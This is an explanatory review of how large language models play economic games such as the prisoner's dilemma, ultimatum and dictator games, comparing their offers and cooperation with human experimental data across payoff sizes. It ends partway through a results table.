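# How language models weigh costs, stakes and reciprocity in strategic games

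## The games, the payoffs and how people play them

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Researchers test it with economic games, short encounters with fixed rules in which the players' choices determine how many points or how much money each receives. Economists and psychologists have run these games with human subjects for more than half a century, and they now run them with large language models too. One reason is that companies have begun to let models shop, negotiate and settle disputes for their customers, and a good result in these tasks depends on whether the other party helps or takes advantage.

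Costs, stakes and reciprocity are easy to confuse. The cost of cooperation is what a player gives up by helping, relative to the benefit the other player receives. The stakes are the overall size of the payoffs. Playing for $1,000 instead of $10 raises the stakes but leaves the ratios between payoffs unchanged. Reciprocity means basing one's move on how the other player has behaved. A sensible player has reason to care a great deal about costs and the other player's past behavior but, according to the standard theory, no reason to care about stakes.

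### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest economic game, as Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, describes it, is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Cooperating helps the pair at a cost to oneself, and defecting takes the private gain. Four letters name the payoffs:

- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects on a cooperator.
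- R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates with a defector.

The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it earns more whatever the other player does. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

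A game counts as a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Most researchers add the condition that 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points (T − R) and makes the other player 3 points better off. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point (P − S) and makes the other player 4 points better off.

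### When cooperation pays

A player who will meet the same partner again can lose that partner's future cooperation by defecting. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game ends after each round with probability w, so it lasts 1/w rounds on average. When w is 1, it is a one-shot game.

Suppose the partner plays a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever. Write δ for the continuation probability, 1 − w. A player who always cooperates with this partner can expect

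R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

and a player who defects now gets T once and P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when the upper sum is no smaller than the lower one, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the usual payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, where both plans are worth 6 points. At a continuation probability of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) derives the same condition in slightly different notation. Grim trigger is the harshest available punishment, so below this threshold no threat can keep two self-interested players cooperating throughout.

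Multiplying every payoff by ten gives values of 50, 30, 10 and 0, and the threshold is 20/40, still 0.5. Any other positive multiplier cancels in the same way. Raising T alone from 5 to 5.5 moves the threshold to 2.5/4.5, about 0.56, so the players must expect a longer game before cooperation is worthwhile. For someone who maximises expected points, the size of the stakes therefore doesn't affect whether to cooperate, but the expected length of the game and the points given up by cooperating, relative to the other payoffs, do.

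Tit-for-tat is better known than grim trigger and more forgiving. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, so it answers one defection with one defection and returns to cooperating as soon as the other player does. The drawback is that a player can defect once, accept the punishment in the next round and go back to cooperating, which earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. With the usual payoffs, this is unprofitable only if the continuation probability is at least 2/3. This threshold does not depend on the stakes either.

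When the players know which round is the last, theory predicts that they will defect in every round, however many there are. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument is called backward induction.

People do not follow backward induction in games with a known end. Their cooperation typically declines and settles between 10% and 20% in the final round, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) also found that payoffs and other parameters affect how much people cooperate at the beginning, although backward induction implies they should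 have no effect.

The threshold predicts cooperation better when the end of the game is uncertain. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. In their seventh repeated game, about 14% of subjects cooperated in the opening round when the continuation probability was below the threshold, and about 49% when it was above. Clearing the threshold is therefore not enough to make most people cooperate. One reason is that the formula leaves out S, the payoff for cooperating while the partner defects. It assumes the partner is ready to cooperate, but a real player can't be sure of that. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect, the threshold under the usual payoffs rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

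The expected length of a repeated game affects people much more once they have played several such games. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated the effect of raising the continuation probability in one game from about 0.1 to about 0.9. Opening cooperation would rise from 49% to 62% among people playing their first repeated game, and from 20% to 81% among people playing their fifteenth. A comparison with a language model therefore depends on whether the human players were novices.

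### Giving, bargaining and trust

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of N players receives an endowment and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by M and shares it equally, so each unit contributed returns M/N to the person who gave it. When M is between 1 and N, the group does best if everyone gives everything, but each member does best by giving nothing. With four players, 20 points each and a multiplier of 1.6, each player ends with 32 if all contribute fully. If one contributes nothing and the rest contribute fully, that player ends with 44 and the other three with 24 each.

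Two further games involve dividing a sum of money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give to another, who has no say. A purely self-interested dictator gives nothing. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a share to the other, the responder. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, so a self-interested proposer would offer the smallest amount possible. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, use both games to test strategic thinking. A player who offers more in the ultimatum game is probably anticipating rejection, since generosity alone would produce equal offers in both.

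In the trust game, a sender can pass any part of an endowment to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. A self-interested receiver keeps it all, so a sender who expects this sends nothing. In the original experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe, 30 of 32 senders still sent money, an average of $5.16 out of $10, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021).

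### The usual human figures

Each of these games has a meta-analysis that pools many experiments. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) covers 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants, and *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) covers 27 studies and 711 groups. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combines 75 results from 37 papers, and *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combines 162 replications with over 23,000 participants. For the dictator game, *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) cites an earlier meta-analysis by Christoph Engel. Affonso collects most of the resulting averages for comparison with models.

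| Game | Self-interested prediction | What people do on average | Main meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one-shot | Defect | About 37% cooperate | Mengel |
| Public goods game | Give nothing | Give about 38% of the endowment | Zelmer |
| Dictator game | Give nothing | Give about 28% | Engel, cited by Larney and colleagues |
| Ultimatum game | Offer the minimum | Offer about 40%; responders reject 16% of offers | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
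| Trust game | Send nothing | Send about half; receivers return about 37% of the tripled sum | Johnson and Mislin |

Trust, on these figures, only just pays. A sender who parts with $5 can expect about $5.55 back.

In public goods games, people start above the average and contribute less as the rounds go on. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, examined 237 such games and found that first contributions average 49% of the endowment and then fall by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, contributions over ten rounds average about 38%, which fits the figure in the table. A model that gives 49% in a single round and a model that gives 38% could therefore both match human play, depending on which round the comparison uses.

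The human figures also may not measure kindness. Burton-Chellew and West argue that contributions decline because many players don't understand the game at first and learn from their own earnings that giving loses money. A common alternative explanation is that people are willing to give but cut back because they resent those who give less. Burton-Chellew and West had some subjects put money into a "black box" without knowing that other people were involved. In small groups with a low return, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds, though neither generosity nor resentment could have been the motive. And in games where giving everything was best for both the giver and the group, people still began at only about 66%. Other researchers dispute how common confusion is, with estimates ranging from 4–10% of participants to about half. If it is common, a model that gives less than people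 do may just be applying the rules more accurately. The human baseline describes what people do, and using it as a target would require further argument.

Studies disagree about how the risk of being exploited and the temptation to defect affect people's cooperation. Mengel found that the risk, measured as P − S relative to P, best explains cooperation in one-shot games. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, re-analysed those data. Once they dropped the games that break the two payoff conditions given above, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect. In their own experiments, with 1,993 participants, cooperation reliably rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Temptation reduced cooperation only among people who played several games with different payoffs. People who saw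 a single game had nothing to compare its payoffs with, which may also matter when an experimenter shows a model one payoff table at a time.

### Why stakes may matter after all

The threshold formula uses points, but people care about what money does for them, and their satisfaction does not rise in proportion to the amount. With the usual payoffs, the step from P to R (1 to 3) is as large as the step from R to T (3 to 5), so the threshold is 1/2. If the payoffs are in dollars, a player will value the two steps about equally. If they are in millions of dollars, going from one million to three probably does more for a person than going from three to five. If the upper step counts for only half as much as the lower, the threshold falls to 1/3. This effect, taken alone, therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain when a lot is at stake.

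Fairness costs more as the stakes rise. Giving away half of $10 costs $5, while giving away half of $1,000 costs $500, and someone willing to give up the smaller sum to be fair may not be willing to give up the larger one. Likewise, a responder in the ultimatum game who would reject a mean offer on principle when the stakes are low may accept the same share when they are high. But a rejection also costs the proposer more, so a cautious proposer might raise the offer. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether higher stakes make offers more or less generous.

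Larger stakes have small measured effects on human offers. Larney and colleagues pooled 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that larger stakes had almost no effect on ultimatum offers (0.02 standard deviations) and slightly reduced dictator giving (0.14). Oosterbeek and colleagues did find a significant decline in ultimatum offers, but it was less than 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest sums in their data. The best-known case of a clearer drop is a high-stakes experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in Northeast India. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no significant relationship between cooperation and the factor multiplying the payoffs. This is what the formula implies, at least over the sums that laboratories can afford to pay.

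### How a language model plays

To have a language model play a game, the experimenter writes a prompt that states the rules, the payoffs and the history so far, and the model answers in text. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) prints its prompt in full. The prompt describes an interaction with "another agent" over several rounds, offers two options named L and R, and lists the points for each combination of choices. It adds that the final reward is the total number of points over all rounds, reports the previous round, and asks for a single letter with no explanation. The labels are deliberately neutral because the prisoner's dilemma very likely appears many times in a model's training text, and the words "cooperate" and "defect" could prompt the model to repeat what it learned about the game there.

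A model's answers contain some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, so a single answer is weak evidence of how the model plays. Pal and colleagues asked 50 times for the opening move and 50 times for the reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. From the five resulting frequencies, they could infer a model's strategy and calculate how it would do against opponents the model had never played. Affonso had models play whole games, with the complete record of earlier rounds in every prompt. Polachek and colleagues queried each model 150 times per condition.

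The resulting percentages don't measure the same thing as human percentages. A 37% cooperation rate among people is the share of people who cooperated, while for a model it is the share of samples in which one system cooperated when given the same question. A different temperature might change the model's rate. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the output nearly deterministic, while Polachek and colleagues kept the default settings, so comparing their results with each other also requires some care.

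The lack of real money matters most when studying the effect of stakes. Oosterbeek et al. and Larney et al. both excluded human studies with hypothetical payments because people may not act as they would with real money. Every payment to a language model is hypothetical, so multiplying the payoffs by ten changes only the text of the prompt. If the model then behaves differently, the cause could be what it learned about how people treat large sums or a quirk in how it handles large numbers, and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

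A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for the outcome people care about. For example, a call centre that judges its staff by the number of calls they finish per hour will get short calls, including some that end before the customer's problem is solved. Points in a game are also a proxy for what a model is supposed to achieve, and the choice of proxy can reverse how players rank. Over ten rounds with the usual payoffs, a player who always defects beats tit-for-tat by 14 points to 9, while two tit-for-tat players draw with 30 points each. Counting wins ranks the defector first, even though each player in the draw scored more than twice as many points.

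## Splitting money when the sum grows ten-thousandfold

Researchers seldom see how people behave when a lot of money is at stake, because someone has to pay it out. A language model costs the same to query whether the prompt mentions 20 rupees or 200,000, so Polachek and colleagues had ten models divide sums of five sizes in the ultimatum and dictator games. They compared the models' ultimatum offers with those of villagers in Northeast India who had played for real money.

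### The village experiment

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, recruited 916 people, half of them proposers and half responders. Each pair had 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees to divide. At local wages, 20 rupees was 1.6 hours' pay and 20,000 was 1,600 hours' pay. Proposers rarely make very low offers in this game, so earlier studies had little data on whether responders would refuse them when the sums were large. To get more low offers, Andersen and colleagues advised proposers to offer the minimum, on the grounds that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero.

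The proposers seem to have listened, since Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, report that 88% of the offers were below 30% of the sum. The table combines the refusal rates from that paper with the average offers that Polachek and colleagues list.

| Sum (rupees) | Proposers | Average offer | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
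| 20 | 201 | 24.2% | 46% |
| 200 | 124 | 17.4% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 109 | 14.4% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 24 | 12.1% | 0% |

The refusal rates cover only participants who had earned nothing beforehand. The others first earned an average of 493 rupees from a task, which made no significant difference to what they offered.

As the sum grew, responders refused less often, even though proposers offered smaller shares of it. In rupees, the average offer rose from about 5 to about 2,400. Andersen and colleagues' main finding is that responders are less likely to refuse the same proportional offer when the stakes are high. The change was gradual. According to the outline *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), which covers both groups of participants, responders still refused more than a quarter of the offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only one out of 24 when it was about a year's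 income.

### What the threat of refusal is worth

Polachek and colleagues test strategic understanding by checking whether a player offers at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game. Any motive for giving in the dictator game also applies in the ultimatum game, and the threat of refusal can only add to it.

How much the proposer should offer depends on how likely responders are to accept. The chances of acceptance below are invented for illustration. The proposer's expected earnings are the amount kept multiplied by the chance of acceptance.

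| Offer | Chance of acceptance, 20 rupees | Proposer expects | Chance of acceptance, 20,000 rupees | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 3.80 | 80% | 15,200 |
| 10% | 40% | 7.20 | 95% | 17,100 |
| 20% | 65% | 10.40 | 98% | 15,680 |
| 30% | 85% | 11.90 | 99% | 13,860 |
| 40% | 95% | 11.40 | 100% | 12,000 |
| 50% | 100% | 10.00 | 100% | 10,000 |

The best of these offers is 30% when the sum is 20 rupees and 10% when it is 20,000.

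The chances of acceptance differ because turning down 10% of 20 rupees costs the responder only 2 rupees, or about ten minutes' pay at the villagers' wages, while turning down 10% of 20,000 rupees costs 2,000 rupees, or 160 hours' pay. Plenty of people would give up ten minutes' pay to punish a greedy proposer, but not many would give up a month's. If the chances of acceptance were the same for both sums, the best share to offer would be the same too. (This assumes a proposer who cares only about expected earnings and not about risk.)

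The villagers' results fit this reasoning. With 20 rupees to divide, the average offer left the proposer about 15, but responders refused nearly half the time, so proposers earned about 8 on average. An equal split would have earned them 10 if responders always accepted it. The advice to offer as little as possible was therefore bad at 20 rupees but much better at 20,000, where proposers earned nearly 17,000 on average.

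### What the models offered

Polachek and colleagues gave the models almost the same instructions as the villagers, including the advice to offer the minimum. They added a fifth sum, 200,000 rupees, partly because inflation had reduced the value of the original amounts. In each prompt, they also specified that the player started with either 0 or 493 rupees in wealth. For the dictator game, they changed the wording so that the second player simply received the money. They queried each model 150 times for every combination of the two games, two levels of wealth and five sums, for a total of 3,000 answers per model.

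The table shows the average share each model offered in the ultimatum game for each sum, followed by its average gift in the dictator game across all five sums. All figures are percentages.

| Player | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 |
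| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 37.4 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 | 48.8 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.8 |

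Two of the model names may be wrong. The text has GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but Polachek and colleagues' list of model identifiers has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The newest model on that list dates from November 2025.

Polachek and colleagues count the first five models in the table as passing the strategic test and the other five as failing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's pass is doubtful because, with 200,000 rupees to divide, it offered 10% as the proposer in the ultimatum game but gave 16% in the dictator game. The other four passing models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game at every sum.

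Some of the failures are large. GPT-4 gave away about half the money as a dictator but offered only 17% to 32% in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse. A selfish player would do the opposite, and a kind one has no reason to give less because the other player can refuse. But GPT-4 may not have misunderstood the game. The ultimatum prompt includes a long argument that the responder should accept any positive amount, while the dictator prompt has only a shorter remark that giving the minimum leaves the proposer with the most money. A model that treats such passages as hints about the expected answer might cut its ultimatum offer more than its gift. Andersen and colleagues' design had no dictator game, so it can't show whether the same pair of instructions would mislead people too.

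The advice also makes it harder to compare generosity. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 offered more than the villagers at all four sums that the models and villagers both faced. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less at all four, and the other four models offered more at some sums and less at others. These counts match the paper's abstract, but the classifications differ elsewhere in the paper. The text lists Kimi K1.5 as offering more than the villagers on average, while the summary table lists it as offering less, which the averages by sum support.

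The villagers made unusually low offers, though, because the instructions had encouraged them to. People in ordinary ultimatum games offer about 40%, which is close to what the four generous models offered. These models may be less suggestible than the villagers rather than more generous. Karagözoğlu and Urhan argue that the advice did no harm to the original experiment because its purpose was to study responders, but that defence doesn't apply to a study that uses the proposers as its human baseline.

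### Did the models respond to the size of the sum?

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share of the money at every step from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Polachek and colleagues suggest that the model can take the value of the stakes into account, but the amounts in rupees make this doubtful. Its average offer was about 1.2 rupees out of 20, 2.6 out of 200 and 6 out of 2,000. A player who always offers one rupee will also offer a smaller share each time, from 5% to 0.5% to 0.05%, without considering the stakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly more than that.

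Higher stakes also wouldn't make such offers harder to refuse. A 10% offer becomes harder to refuse as the sum grows because the responder would give up more money, but refusing a one-rupee offer always costs one rupee.

GPT-5.1 matches the villagers' pattern better, though Polachek and colleagues classify it as irregular. Its offers fell at each step up to 20,000 rupees, from 49.7% to 41.8%, and rose only at 200,000, a sum no villager had to divide. The decline was still much smaller than the villagers'. Against responders like those the villagers faced, GPT-5.1 would have done well with 20 rupees, but with 20,000 it would have kept at most about 11,600, some 5,000 less than the average villager earned.

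Several of the other models changed their offers in ways that are hard to explain by how they might value the money. Their replies seem to depend on the particular number in the prompt. Kimi K1.5 offered exactly one rupee every time when the sum was 200, an average of 19% when it was 2,000, and almost nothing again at 20,000. Opus 4.1 went from 37% at 200 rupees to 8% at 2,000. In the dictator game, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in every answer at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly a fifth in every answer at 2,000.

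Polachek and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the average effect of the stakes. Among the villagers, each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the offer by about 4.6 percentage points. The closest models were Opus 4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose offers fell by between 2 and 2.3 points. Since Opus 4.1's offers vary erratically and Gemini 1.5 Pro's are close to the smallest possible amount, a similar average slope is weak evidence that a model is weighing the same things as a person.

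### Prior wealth and the request to act human

All the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less when the prompt gave them 493 rupees of prior wealth. The drop was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and less than 5 for the rest. Wealth made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. Wealth could plausibly raise or lower offers, because a richer proposer can better afford both to be generous and to risk a refusal.

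The comparison also isn't quite fair to the models. A villager who hadn't taken part in the paid task still had a home, a livelihood and perhaps some savings. A model whose prompt gives it 0 rupees in wealth is playing someone with no money at all. The gap between that and the 493-rupee condition seems much bigger than any difference the villagers experienced.

To test whether models could imitate people, Polachek and colleagues reran the ultimatum game with an added instruction to respond as if human. The original prompt already opened with nearly the same instruction, so the second version tests the effect of repeating it just before the answer. Repetition raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 percentage points, Opus 4.1's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15. Offers from DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose by 3 to 8 points. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 hardly changed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo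 and Sonnet 4.5 offered less.

For Opus 4.1, repeating one short request had about nine times the effect of multiplying the money by ten. The repetition reduced the fall in its offers from about 4.4 points for each tenfold increase in the sum, nearly the villagers' rate, to about half a point. Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers, whatever the sum or the prior wealth. Asking these two models more insistently to behave like people made their response to the stakes, which the experiment was designed to measure, less like the villagers'.

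### How DeepSeek-R1 arrives at its offers

DeepSeek-R1 almost never gave anything in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out its working at length before it answers. Polachek and colleagues print two examples, both with 20 rupees to divide and 493 in prior wealth.

In the first, the model starts from the theoretical result that one rupee should be enough, then takes into account that people often reject offers below 20%. It calculates that 20% of 20 is 4, goes through 3, 4 and 6, and chooses 5 as safer. The ultimatum game calls for this kind of reasoning, which is close to the calculation in the invented example above.

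The second example is more muddled. The model goes back and forth between 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees, and much of its working is about what the prompt's writer wants. The instructions point to 1, but the request to act human suggests a higher offer. The model considers whether the experiment might be testing if it follows rational advice, and settles on 5. A model's written working doesn't always show what produced its answer, but here it suggests that the offer depends on two guesses, one about the responder and one about the experimenter. Both examples are untypical, since DeepSeek-R1's average offer for this sum was only about 1.3 rupees.

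Polachek and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as the only one of the ten models that reasons before answering, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does too, and it offered over a third of the money. These results therefore don't show that reasoning makes models stingy. For the models that don't reason first, the instruction to reply with only a number ruled out any visible working, though some of them didn't always obey it. Polachek and colleagues had to discard about a fifth of GPT-3.5 Turbo's ultimatum answers, including more than a third of those for 2,000 rupees.

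### Can imaginary money carry stakes?

No model stood to gain or lose anything, but this objection isn't decisive, because people do respond to the size of imaginary sums. In *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, Novakova and Flegr (2013) asked 524 biology students in Prague what they would offer in both games, and the least they would accept, if the sum were 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 Czech crowns (about $1 to $10,000). The students answered by questionnaire and received no money.

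| | 20 crowns | 200,000 crowns |
|---|---|---|
| Average ultimatum offer | 45.8% | 37.2% |
| Average dictator gift | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Average minimum acceptable offer | 41.9% | 30.1% |

All three averages fell at every step in between. The trend did not differ significantly between students who saw all five amounts and those who saw just one, so they weren't merely reacting to the contrast between questions. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a smaller study with a similar result, in which lawyers offered an average of 43% of an imaginary $10 and 36% of an imaginary $10,000.

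The students are probably a better baseline for the models than the villagers. They played with sums over the same ten-thousandfold range, but they weren't paid and nobody advised them to offer the minimum. Their ultimatum offers fell by about 2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the sum, roughly half the villagers' rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's offers were close to the students' at both the smallest and largest sums, falling from 44.8% to 34.0%, but nearly all of that decline came with the first increase in the sum.

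So imaginary money can matter to someone who knows what a month's wages would mean to them. A model could in principle respond the same way, based on what it has learned about people. The ultimatum game is a good place to test this because a larger sum gives the proposer a reason to behave differently. Multiplying every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma gives no such reason to a player who maximises points. A model that had learned how people value money should at least respond to larger sums in a consistent direction, as the students did, but most of the ten models didn't.

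The lack of payment may also affect the strategic test. Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, had people play either for up to $1 or for points that had no effect on their earnings. With money, the average ultimatum offer was 49.7% and the average dictator gift 33.2%; without it, they were 46.1% and 43.8%. The gap between the games shrank from 16.5 percentage points to 2.3, mostly because giving away worthless points is easy. A model that gives nearly equal shares in both games might therefore be behaving much like an unpaid person.

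But this can't explain why GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 offered far less in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators. Novakova and Flegr's students still showed a gap of 14 to 18 points between the two games, even though they weren't paid. The students answered questions about both games on one questionnaire, which may have drawn their attention to the difference, whereas the models saw one game at a time.

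A decline in offers is also a doubtful standard for human behavior, because only 24 villagers made offers at the highest stake, and the average share they offered was not significantly different from the average at 2,000 rupees. Larney and colleagues, who found almost no effect of stakes across 13 ultimatum comparisons, put the effect in Andersen and colleagues' experiment at 0.27 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.62. Without that experiment, their data show no tendency for bigger differences in stakes to have bigger effects. A model that offers about the same share at every sum therefore differs from the villagers but is consistent with the pooled evidence. The evidence for the drop in refusals is stronger, because Larney and colleagues' results concern only proposers, and Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe several other experiments in which responders became more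 accepting as the stakes rose.

### Models as responders

Polachek and colleagues didn't include the responder's role, which tests more directly whether a model takes costs into account, since refusing an offer means giving up a known amount.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai asked several models to play the responder to every possible whole-dollar split of $10. The largest model's answers agreed closely with human decisions. It almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing. The smaller models accepted at the same rate whatever the offer. Because the sum was always $10, the experiment couldn't show whether the largest model would have accepted a 10% share of a much larger sum.

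*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closer, presenting models with every split that gives the responder less than half, for pots of several sizes, after prompts designed to induce an emotion. Most models refused more often when the prompt induced sadness or disgust, as people do. The paper suggests this may be because the ultimatum game is so well known that the training data covers how emotions affect play. A model that refused less often as the pot grew might also be reflecting its training data, since that result is in the literature too.

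Real payment probably affects responders more than proposers. In Lisa Cameron's experiment in Indonesia, which Karagözoğlu and Urhan summarise, proposers offered about the same whether the money was real or hypothetical, but responders were less willing to accept low offers when it was hypothetical. Responders give up no money when they reject a hypothetical offer. A model never has anything to lose, so frequent refusals by a model at high stakes would be hard to interpret as a willingness to give up money for fairness.

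It is also unclear what a model's refusal would achieve. A person who refuses a low offer punishes the proposer for breaking a norm. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) argues that a machine's refusal has no such meaning. It hypothesises that people will think it less appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf, giving up that person's money, than for the person to refuse it.

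People may not treat a machine's offers like a person's. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a brain-imaging study of 28 people in China, who refused unfair offers less often when the sums were large, but only when the proposer was a person rather than a computer. Large sums led people in the Indian villages to accept small shares, but if this result holds more widely, they may not have that effect when a model makes the offer.

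## Multiplying every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Multiplying every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number shouldn't affect a player who only wants points. If a model's moves change, it is responding to something other than the incentives.

One team has reported this test three times, with changing results. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in English and Vietnamese. An early version of the follow-up, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), added three languages and concluded that models cooperate more as the stakes grow. The final version replaced those games with 10,000 games between newer models, whose cooperation often moved in opposite directions as the stakes grew.

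### The game

The team used FAIRGAME, an open-source program that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) describe. An experimenter gives it a file of settings and a prompt template for each language. In every round, the program adds the payoffs and the history so far to the template, sends it to both players and reads a move from each reply.

The prompt describes a criminal interrogation. The numbers are penalties, and each player aims to keep their total as low as possible. The moves have neutral names, Option A and Option B. The table shows a player's own penalty.

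| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A (defect) | 6 | 0 |
| Choose B (cooperate) | 10 | 2 |

The penalties are T = 0, R = 2, P = 6 and S = 10, so smaller numbers are better. Option A (defection) always gives a player the lower penalty, but two players who both choose B get 2 each, compared with 6 each if both choose A. A multiplier of 0.1 turns the penalties into 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and a multiplier of 10 turns them into 0, 20, 60 and 100. Both players know that the game lasts ten rounds, so backward induction predicts defection in every round at every multiplier.

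Each model played against a copy of itself. The prompt also gave each player a one-line personality, "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", without revealing the other player's. The early version had 1,800 games, covering three models, three multipliers, five languages and four pairings of personalities, with ten repetitions of each combination.

### The 2024 models and the small open ones

The early version tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all from 2024. Overall, the models cooperated more at multipliers of 1 and 10 than at 0.1, with almost all of the increase between 0.1 and 1. By one estimate, the share of play that looked like constant defection was 48% at 0.1, 28% at 1 and 30% at 10. Claude 3.5 Haiku's cooperation rose by about 25 percentage points, while Mistral Large's hardly changed. Language also affected the results, and in Arabic even pairs of "cooperative"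 players defected unusually often.

Han and colleagues then ran 3,600 games of 30 rounds each with three small models whose weights are publicly available, using multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation was again low at the smallest multipliers and highest at 1 and 10, but at 100 and 1,000 it stopped rising and in some cases fell. As the multiplier grew, Qwen3 8B's cooperation rate rose from about a quarter to about two-thirds, then fell partway back. Gemma-3 12B was fairly cooperative at every multiplier, and Llama-3.1 8B tended to defect. Unlike the proprietary models, none of the three defected more as the last round approached.

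### Newer models disagree

The final version covers ten multipliers and five newer models, with a sixth in the appendix. Most of the models are the small, cheap ones in their makers' ranges. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves at six of the multipliers.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 |
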